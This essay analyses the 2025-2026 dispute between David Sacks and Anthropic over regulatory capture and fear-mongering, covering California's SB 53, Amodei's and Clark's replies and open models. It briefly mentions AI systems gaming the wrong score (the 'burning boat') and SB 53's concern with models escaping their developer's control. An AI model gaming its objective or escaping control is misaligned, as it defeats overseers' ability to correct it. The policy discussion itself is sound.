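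The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is the weakest. State legislators were already introducing hundreds of AI bills the year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law on safety protocols. Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, could not remember the company ever endorsing another state bill outright. Anthropic had asked for SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, to be weakened considerably, and even then did not endorse it. He thought the company would oppose the vast majority of state AI bills if asked. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total. It likewise found little evidence that the company was the sole cause of the state laws.

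It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that Anthropic was an important backer of one significant state law and opposed the White House's plan to block the rest. Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly, and it had lobbied against the moratorium on such laws. That is a real policy disagreement, but it falls far short of causing a national "frenzy". Mowshowitz, who sides firmly with Anthropic in this dispute, wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. If Mowshowitz is right, the only state bill the company had clearly endorsed was one that Sacks found acceptable.

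### Clark's replies

Clark replied to Sacks on X in a friendly tone. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that its coding models were helping thousands of entrepreneurs start companies. Working with start-ups had taught Anthropic, he said, that simple rules could help everyone if they exempted companies below a certain size. He argued that AI should carry labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. He thought transparency now would make a harsh reaction later, like the one against nuclear power, less likely. He called SB 53 a "lightweight" law that would produce useful evidence for federal rules, and he offered to work with Sacks and his team.

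Clark was a little sharper with Bloomberg, calling the attack "perplexing" in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and that, where it held "a slightly different view", it said so factually. He found it "very bizarre" that others were not doing the same. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced a national law.

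These replies dealt with start-ups and the states, but Clark neither defended the essay's warnings nor took them back. His tone had changed markedly since Monday, when he described AI as a mysterious creature that frightened him. Now he was comparing AI regulation to food labeling. The two positions are consistent, since he had also asked for little more than disclosure in the essay. But it is unclear why he asks for so little if he believes the danger is as serious as he described.

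People from opposite camps asked a harder version of this question. Keith Rabois, a Republican technology investor whose husband worked in the administration, argued that if Anthropic believed what it said about safety, it could shut down and lobby instead, according to a reposted CNBC report, *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that the company's staff were genuinely worried but said that by building AI they made it "okay for anybody to build AI". He was quoted in Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, which concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Anthropic's usual answer is that a cautious company at the front can influence the others, but Clark did not repeat it that week.

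### Sacks's denial that he was targeting Anthropic

In a Bloomberg column published on Wednesday 15 October, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) wrote that Sacks had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks responded on X the next day. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, noting that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for use across the government. He blamed Anthropic for the trouble, saying its strategy with officials and the press had been "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

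As evidence, Sacks listed Amodei's remark comparing Trump to a "feudal warlord", Anthropic's public opposition to the moratorium and to parts of the administration's policy on chips and the Middle East, and its Biden-era hires. He also told Anthropic, in effect, not to complain about being targeted when the administration had only disagreed with it.

The approval of Claude is fair evidence that Sacks had not tried to cut Anthropic off from government work by that summer. It is weaker evidence about October, and public criticism by the president's main AI adviser can hurt a company without any formal action. His list also mixes policy disagreement with loyalty. Opposing the moratorium is the kind of policy disagreement that Sacks said he was entitled to express about Anthropic, so Anthropic was presumably entitled to do the same about him. An insult from before the election and the hiring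 of Democrats are about loyalty and have no bearing on whether Clark's warnings were exaggerated.

There is also some tension between Sacks's posts of Tuesday and Thursday. Zeff pointed out that a truly sophisticated plan to capture regulation "probably wouldn't involve making an enemy out of the federal government". Sacks could reply that Anthropic might seek favourable rules in Democratic states, where a quarrel with Trump would do it little harm, and he made a similar argument four days later.

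Sriram Krishnan also criticised the safety movement in a post that week. OpenAI was meanwhile defending subpoenas demanding documents from Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Zeff covered the subpoenas and the Sacks dispute together, but reported nothing to suggest that Sacks and OpenAI had coordinated. Many of the nonprofit leaders he contacted would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation against their groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, spoke openly and suggested that Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing.

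### Hoffman, Sacks and Musk

On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He said he thought several companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, were trying to deploy AI safely and for the benefit of society. He added that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, and mentioned "bots that sometimes go full-fascist". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted this as a jab at Musk's company xAI.

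Hoffman is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and he disclosed that day that the firm had invested in Anthropic. According to a copy of CNBC's report on Newsio (2025), he was also an early investor in OpenAI and still owned shares in it. His praise for either company is therefore weak evidence of its good character, though his disclosure lets readers take his financial interest in Anthropic into account.

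Sacks attacked Hoffman's politics instead. He called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and wrote that Hoffman's support for Anthropic was all anyone needed to know (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*; 404 Media). Musk replied, "Indeed." He was no more neutral than Hoffman, since he competed with Anthropic and was apparently the target of Hoffman's jab. Hoffman told Sacks that he evidently hadn't read the post and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation".

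Mowshowitz thought that Sacks was trying to turn AI safety into a partisan issue, so that Republicans would dislike Anthropic simply because an opponent of Trump liked it. The reply to Hoffman seems to serve no other purpose, since it contains no claim about AI or regulation. Hoffman's politics, which Republicans had good reason to distrust, are not evidence of whether a California law on safety protocols would hurt start-ups.

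Sacks returned to policy that day, writing that the "real issue" was Anthropic's wish to use Democratic states such as California to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules on the technology. That would explain why a company seeking favourable rules might not mind a fight with Washington. On Tuesday he had accused Anthropic of seeking commercial advantage, and by the following Monday he was also accusing it of pursuing a political agenda. The one state law Anthropic had backed, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, does not fit the second accusation well, because its requirement that developers publish safety protocols doesn't govern what their models say about politics. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical mandates.

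### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei published his statement the next day. He referred to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's positions, but did not name Sacks or mention Clark's essay. He began and ended by referring to Vice President Vance. In between, he explained where Anthropic agreed with the administration and why it preferred a national standard, and argued that its models were not unusually biased.

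Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) read the statement as damage control by a company that had not changed its positions. 404 Media thought Amodei was trying to calm investors. Both explanations fit the text. Amodei reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, which would interest investors. He also listed government contracts and events with Trump's officials, which would interest the White House. He mentioned "a good conversation" with the president at an energy summit in Pennsylvania.

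Amodei conceded little of substance. He acknowledged that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and supported SB 53, but both positions were already widely known. He also repeated the company's preference for a single federal standard, which it had stated when it endorsed SB 53, so he was not retreating under pressure. He still disagreed with Sacks about what should happen while Congress failed to act, and insisted that "we can't wait for Congress".

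Amodei's best rebuttal was to the claim about start-ups. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that Anthropic had supported this exemption and "proposed an early version of it", and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption is strong evidence that the law spares small companies, but the argument about customers is weaker. A start-up that buys Claude to build an accounting tool helps Anthropic, but one that hopes to train a better model than Claude is a future rival, and Anthropic could want it to fail. A critic such as Sacks could also point out that Amodei had just confirmed that his company helped to shape the law.

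Sacks had said that week that the United States was in an AI race and that China was its main competitor. Amodei replied that the real danger to American leadership was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, not one state law covering only the largest companies. He cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, as allies on this point, which let him disagree with Sacks without taking a Democratic position. Amodei also cited research to answer the accusation of political bias.

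Amodei barely addressed the charge of fear-mongering. He wrote that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", but he did not describe any of the risks that Clark had written about, such as AI that helps to design its successors. He also did not explain whether stricter rules would help Anthropic against its competitors, or address the "feudal warlord" remark and the refusal to allow domestic surveillance. He raised Clark's central worry only once, when explaining why no model is perfectly balanced on politics. He wrote that models learn in ways that "are not yet well-understood" and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs", which is very close to what Clark had said when he described AI systems as creatures.

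The cleverest part of Amodei's statement was its use of Vance. On Thursday 16 October, the day Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, Vance had told Newsmax that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the country should maximise the good and minimise the bad. Amodei quoted this and wrote that it "perfectly captures our view". Vance outranked Sacks and, in Paris, had shown the same suspicion as Sacks of companies that ask for safety rules. If Anthropic shared Vance's view, it was harder to call the company a foe of the administration, and Sacks could not easily attack that view without attacking the vice president.

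But the agreement was slight, since almost nobody would object to maximising the good and minimising the bad, and Vance had different harms in mind from Clark's. According to The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT's 'Weird Porn' Venture*, Vance was contrasting cures for diseases with AI-generated pornography, two days after Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults. He also said that AI was "still in many cases very dumb", which is hard to reconcile with Clark's fear of it. Amodei repeated the point about medicine but left out the pornography, referring only to applications that were "harmful". Vance had also mentioned surveillance among his worries, but Amodei did not quote him on it, even though it was the subject on which Anthropic had most recently angered the White House.

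The accusations continued in August 2026, after Sacks had left the czar's post. On Sacks's podcast, the investor Gavin Baker claimed, citing people he trusted but did not name, that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Amodei, who rarely posts on X, responded there at length, defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and the way it talks about risk.

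## The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy. Vance had voiced a milder suspicion in Paris, when he told officials to be wary of incumbents asking for safety rules. Economists and political scientists have argued over the term "regulatory capture" for half a century. By the standards they have developed, the charge fits poorly with the law Anthropic supported in 2025 and somewhat better with the disputes of 2026.

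### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which the government designs and runs mainly for that industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry would ask the government for rules instead of money because money would attract newcomers who would claim a share, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit for existing companies.

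Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. American oil refiners, for example, preferred import quotas to cash. The quotas cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Established airlines did even better, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

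George Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article on economic regulation, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the article became closely identified with the idea. Later writers found his conclusion too sweeping, and an essay in ProMarket objected to his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman kept much of the theory but pointed out that a rule can do good and still burden small companies. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small ones can. Similarly, the Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close.

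The most useful test comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They think people diagnose capture far too readily. Anyone who alleges it, they argue, should first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted to bring about much of that change. Showing that the industry had a motive isn't enough, just as a man's quarrel with his father shortly before the father's murder would make him a suspect but wouldn't justify convicting him. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding test may miss some real cases.

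They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a wholly new system, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public still gains from having it. They describe a third kind, "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or removed. One of their examples is the use of federal power to cancel state rules.

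Asking for a rule, gaining from it and capturing the government are different things, though they are easily confused. Suppose a bakery chain lobbies for hygiene inspections. It may gain if customers start to trust its bread more than a street stall's, but if the inspections mainly stop people getting ill, the chain has not captured the government. Capture would begin if the chain persuaded the inspectors to fail rivals with clean kitchens. A chain can also gain from inspections it never wanted, or ask for them and lose money.

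Some features of AI make capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Officials who don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and these people often work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can happen without corruption. That paper, which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens would also try to make such a regulator serve their interests.

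Capture can also mean too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 groups or individuals who worked on AI policy in government, universities and civil society, none of them then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and most thought that American AI policy was not yet captured. The sample is small and the interviews took place more than a year before Sacks's posts, but they suggest that people who followed the subject were not mainly worried, as Stigler was, about rules that keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that served the accuser's business. Their examples included statements by Marc Andreessen and his firm.

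### Sacks's argument and the California law

Sacks never set out his argument at length, but his posts and later podcast remarks suggest his view was that Anthropic campaigns for AI rules because they cost small companies more, relative to their size, than they cost Anthropic. In this account, Anthropic is also the main cause of the wave of state laws that is hurting start-ups.

Anthropic does campaign for rules. It publicly backed SB 53 before the bill passed, while OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it", as The Decoder reported. Whether the rules hurt small companies depends on their content, and SB 53 is the obvious law to examine because Anthropic endorsed it.

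The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law mostly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. To meet the definition, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

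The duties depend on both thresholds. The table compares two start-ups, each with revenue of $20 million, with a large developer.

| | Start-up that builds products on another company's model | Start-up that trains its own model above 10²⁶ operations | Developer above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
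| Report when releasing a model | No duty | Basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and any outside testing |
| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | No duty | Send summaries to the state's emergency office, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | No duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
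| Safety staff who report dangers | No special duty | Must not silence or punish them | Same, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the disclosure rules | None | None | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 places some duties only on large developers. If those duties cost $2 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork, and the law placed them on every company, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4 per cent. Sacks would then have a good point, because the start-up's burden would be 25 times heavier relative to its revenue. As written, though, a start-up that builds an accounting tool on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under the law. One that trains a frontier model must publish what amounts to a product description, which it would probably write anyway,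 and report any disaster.

Very few companies with $20 million in revenue would be in the latter position. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined the same computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, which gives a rough idea of the sums involved. A start-up that lightly retrains someone else's large open model appears to stay outside SB 53. The law counts fine-tuning towards a model's 10²⁶ operations, but it defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself used or intends to use.

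The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies that can incur it. It is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.014 per cent of the $7 billion annualised revenue that Anthropic announced in October 2025. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Business groups attacked SB 53 for being too easy on small developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size", since a small company can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened on frontier models also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The trade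 groups had an interest in spreading the burden, and they had many other objections, including the size of the fines. Still, their complaint is very hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the state rules Anthropic supported were crushing start-ups.

### Anthropic's motive

Even if SB 53 spares start-ups, Anthropic might have backed it to gain a commercial edge over other large developers. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" it already followed. It would therefore have less to change than a rival that published little about safety. Anthropic also said that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

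Both could be true, and the public may gain as well. Anthropic's letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, which limits the advantage it could expect over its biggest competitors. Any advantage would hurt large companies, not the small ones Sacks said he was protecting.

Amodei's best evidence about motive is that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. A critic could reply that exemptions for small firms are often needed to get a law passed. Stigler noticed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refiners, for example, got import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 per cent. The exemption therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic is selfless, but it does make the motive Sacks alleged unlikely, because a company that wanted to keep newcomers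 out would hardly support a law that puts fewer duties on a newcomer training the same kind of model.

SB 53 also gives an established company little regulatory power to capture. No agency decides whether a developer may train or release a model. California's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue over violations. A developer with influence over the emergency office might get a more sympathetic reading of its incident reports, but it couldn't block a competitor, as an airline that controlled the Civil Aeronautics Board could.

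If anything, the industry's influence on SB 53 looks more like the weakening of rules that experts described to Wei and colleagues. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. Some of these changes protect younger companies, but dropping the audits, which would have begun in 2030, mainly relieved large ones. Whether this is weak capture or sensible compromise depends on how much good the audits would have done.

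### Who wrote and supported the state laws

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' activity has even less support. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53. Its official sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than fifty supporters registered with the committee alongside Anthropic, including the state's labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and the University of California. Earlier versions of the bill had passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the committee 10 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it in September.

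The bill drew on the report of Newsom's expert group. One of the group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic later announced that it was hiring him as its first chief global affairs officer. A critic of Anthropic might point to this hire, because movement between government work and industry is a classic route to capture. Cuéllar had contributed a chapter to Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. But nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his advice, and his group's advice on company size went against the revenue exemption Anthropic wanted.

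Most state AI laws have little to do with frontier developers. States had passed more than 100 by the end of 2025, and most of them dealt with deepfakes or required disclosures about how AI models work, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. New York's legislature had passed a bill on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, before California passed SB 53. To blame Anthropic for this legislation, Sacks would need to show that legislators wouldn't have acted without it, and he never has.

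### A better version of the charge

A critic could argue more plausibly that the policies Anthropic supports will help large companies, whatever its motives.

Part of the accusation concerns the number of different state laws. Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." If checking the law in each state cost $50,000, the $2.5 million total would be 12.5 per cent of revenue for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, and half a per cent for a company with $500 million. States also set different rules for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, gave them 72 hours. The New York bill also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat.

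Bills on frontier developers are a poor example of the danger to start-ups because they target large companies. Laws on deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots can apply to much smaller ones. Anthropic opposed the moratorium that would have blocked many such laws, so it bears a small part of the responsibility for whatever burdens they impose, though its opposition made little difference to the near-unanimous Senate vote. SB 53 makes some room for the federal standard that Anthropic preferred, since California can let developers satisfy the law's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. The law also overrides newer city and county rules on the same risks.

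The thresholds might also fall. In GovBuddy's text of SB 53, the legislature finds that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to aim for definitions that cover well-resourced developers at the frontier, which could mean raising a threshold as easily as lowering it. Even if the thresholds stay the same, computing gets cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, though the revenue threshold will protect many of them from the heavier duties. A start-up founder may reasonably worry about lower thresholds, but legislators would have to pass another law to change either number.

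Equal rules can also be harder to satisfy for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a safeguard later or cut off a dangerous user, while one that has released its weights usually can't. The trade groups wanted SB 53 to state clearly that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unrelated party has substantially modified it. The final law excludes some cases in which other software caused the harm, but it doesn't include the rule they requested. However, it doesn't prohibit open models or require developers to be able to recall them.

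Pre-approval is the most serious concern, because it would give officials the power that Stigler feared. A regulator that must approve every model could delay a competitor or set a test that only the leading companies know how to pass. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reports by the time they release a model, but it doesn't require them to get anyone's approval. Neil Chilson had predicted that disclosure would lead to compulsory testing, and events in 2026 gave his prediction some support.

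### Sacks's investments and the counter-charge

Sacks faced a similar accusation. On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends" (SFist, *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself*, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Sacks, White House Tech Adviser, Denies NYT Conflict Claims*, the Times found that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, 449 of them with ties to AI, while advising Trump. The newspaper also reported that he had pushed for looser limits on AI chip exports before the government approved a sale of 500,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates, which some White House officials thought could endanger national security.

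The number of investments is a poor measure of how much Sacks stood to gain. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* noted that 438 of the holdings were in software or hardware companies that presented themselves as AI companies but weren't necessarily, which was true of much of the technology industry in 2025. A tiny stake in a payroll company with a chatbot would give an investor little reason to change national policy, but a venture capitalist with hundreds of such stakes would benefit from almost anything that made AI start-ups more valuable, including the removal of state rules.

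Sacks needed his ethics waivers to work on AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St Louis, told NPR that they were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his public waivers. Michigan Public confirmed that he had given up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* (2025) reports that his lawyers accused the Times of ignoring ethics guidance and relying on debunked allegations to support a conclusion it had already reached. The Times stood by its reporting.

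The sales are evidence in Sacks's favour, since someone who took the job mainly to get rich would probably have tried to keep all his holdings. The waivers gave him permission to take part, but they don't rule out the possibility that his remaining investments affected his judgement.

Many of the people closest to Sacks had similar interests. Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan had been a partner, lobbied for months to override state AI laws, as did OpenAI and Google. The Revolving Door Project found that the firm's two founders each gave $2.5 million to a political group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, less than two weeks after the Times investigation. Sacks also discussed Anthropic's supposed strategy with the founders on the firm's podcast. In its description of the *David Sacks* episode, the firm promised to expose "the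 regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies".

All this resembles corrosive capture, in which an industry uses its influence to remove rules. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats AI companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. But the case against Sacks has the same gaps as his case against Anthropic. His critics have shown that he had a motive and an opportunity, and that the policy pleased his friends, but not that it hurt the public or that he would have given different advice without his investments. Whether it hurt the public depends on how useful the state laws were. Sacks had distrusted AI regulation since at least 2023. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's AI policy, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement, not his conflicts of interest.

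An important difference between the cases is that Anthropic is a private company, which everyone expects to lobby, while Sacks was a public official who had a duty to the public and helped write the policies in question. In October 2025 Anthropic had no support from a federal regulator and was in conflict with the White House, whereas the companies that wanted to override state laws got an order from the president. If financial interest plus a favourable policy were enough to prove capture, it would be easier to prove in Sacks's case than in Anthropic's.

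OpenAI and Google's lobbying also counts against his theory. If he were right, these incumbents would have welcomed state rules that kept start-ups out, but they tried to have the rules blocked. Perhaps they thought they would lose more from the rules than they gained from being protected against start-ups, but then the same would be true of Anthropic.

### Open models and the "DMV for AI"

In July 2026, after leaving the czar's post, Sacks accused Anthropic on the *All-In* podcast of trying to restrict open models (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Critics were calling Chinese open models tainted because their developers had allegedly stolen intellectual property from American companies. Sacks said this label would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

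He gave more detailed reasons than he had in October. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American company can run and retrain the model on its own computers without sending data to China. He said the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had both built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. He agreed that taking a company's private weights would be theft, but he thought distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, was different. AI companies defend their right to train on other people's writing online, so in his view they can't consistently object when others train on their models' outputs. He suggested that Anthropic improve its own safeguards and enforce its terms of service.

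The comparison is partly fair, though a company that distils Claude may be breaking a contract it accepted, which someone reading a public web page usually isn't. The argument about competition is stronger. Stigler observed that industries often ask the government to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. An open model is a substitute for Claude, and a start-up that can run one cheaply has less reason to pay Anthropic. Amodei's October defence, that start-ups are Anthropic's customers, doesn't rebut this argument, since a seller can value its customers and still prefer that they have no other supplier.

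Restrictions on open models would fit Sacks's charge much better than SB 53 did, because they could raise costs for small companies and bring Anthropic more business. They might still be justified, because Anthropic has a legitimate interest in protecting what it spends billions of dollars to develop, and bad actors can strip the safeguards from an open model. Amodei wrote in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Whether that answers Sacks's charge depends on how much room the rules would leave.

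In August, after Amodei defended his approach on X, Sacks objected that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state departments of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with long waits. He wrote that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. He added that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

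The point about queues is a good one, especially for newcomers. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by then. If a new model waited three months for approval, the company could keep earning about $16 billion a quarter from its existing ones. A start-up waiting to release its first model would earn nothing from it and still have to pay its staff. The delay would therefore burden the smaller company most, which is what Sacks had wrongly said SB 53 would do.

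Exempting some companies or models could remove most of this problem. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or less capable models. If a regulator tested only the most advanced models, a start-up with an ordinary model would not have to wait for a test. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model still would, unless the rule also exempted companies with low revenue. But that exemption might leave a very dangerous model untested, as California's business groups had warned.

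Fortune's Jeremy Kahn thought Sacks was offering a false choice between regulation and competition. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. He also noted that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. The restaurant comparison is limited because a frontier model costs vastly more than a restaurant and far fewer companies could survive a long delay. Drug approval is a closer comparison, and as Peltzman noted, it protects patients but puts small firms at some disadvantage.

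Sacks's DMV comparison also partly weakens his argument, because a DMV has to license anyone who passes the test and doesn't decide whether the state already has enough drivers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, could keep a safe airline out of the market. An AI regulator with published tests, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would be slower than no regulator, but Anthropic would find it much harder to use against a rival than one that could refuse approval at will. By then Trump's June order had already set up voluntary government testing before release.

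Sacks still lacked evidence of intent. Anthropic's communications chief dismissed Gavin Baker's second-hand story about a single surviving private company as "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Amodei wrote that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive. Because the story is unsourced and the company denies it, it can't establish why Anthropic wants a regulator. Sacks's case was better in 2026 because the policies at issue could have given a large developer real power over smaller ones, and because Anthropic had much more to protect, with about nine times the revenue it had reported the previous October.

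## The accusation of fear-mongering

When Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, he might have meant that its leaders did not believe their own warnings, or that the warnings were unfounded. Either could be true without the other. For example, a roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof will collapse within a year, and offers to replace it for $20,000, may believe this and be wrong, perhaps because he spends his days looking at bad roofs. Or he may be inventing the danger to get the work, and the roof may happen to be rotten anyway. His profit is a good reason for her to get a second opinion, but someone still has to inspect the roof to find out whether it is sound.

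What Anthropic's leaders said before they had a product, and what they have lost by giving warnings, helps to show whether they are sincere. It is almost no evidence of whether they are right. Evidence for that has to come from experiments, outside checks and later events. Accuracy matters more for policy because, whatever the company's motives, a government can act sensibly on a true warning and do a lot of damage by acting on a false one.

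### Whether Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is that Amodei started making them about seven years before Anthropic released Claude in 2023. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as its first-named author, discussed accidents that badly designed AI systems might cause. That December, he and Clark published their recording of the burning boat. Clark remembers Amodei saying that he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". They were then working at OpenAI, a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

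The 2016 warnings don't settle whether the 2025 ones were exaggerated, because a person can believe in a danger and still overstate it once there is money in doing so. The earlier warnings were also much milder. They were about programs that chase the wrong score, and nobody described those programs as creatures.

The warnings have also hurt Anthropic politically, though it is hard to say how much, because officials also resented its hires, its position on chips and Amodei's opinion of Trump. Amodei could easily have dropped the subject after the October clash, but in January 2026 he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only one or two years away, and complained that some American policymakers deny that AI poses any risks at all. He called the essay "possibly futile". If Anthropic had seen the warnings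 purely as marketing, it would probably have changed its marketing by then.

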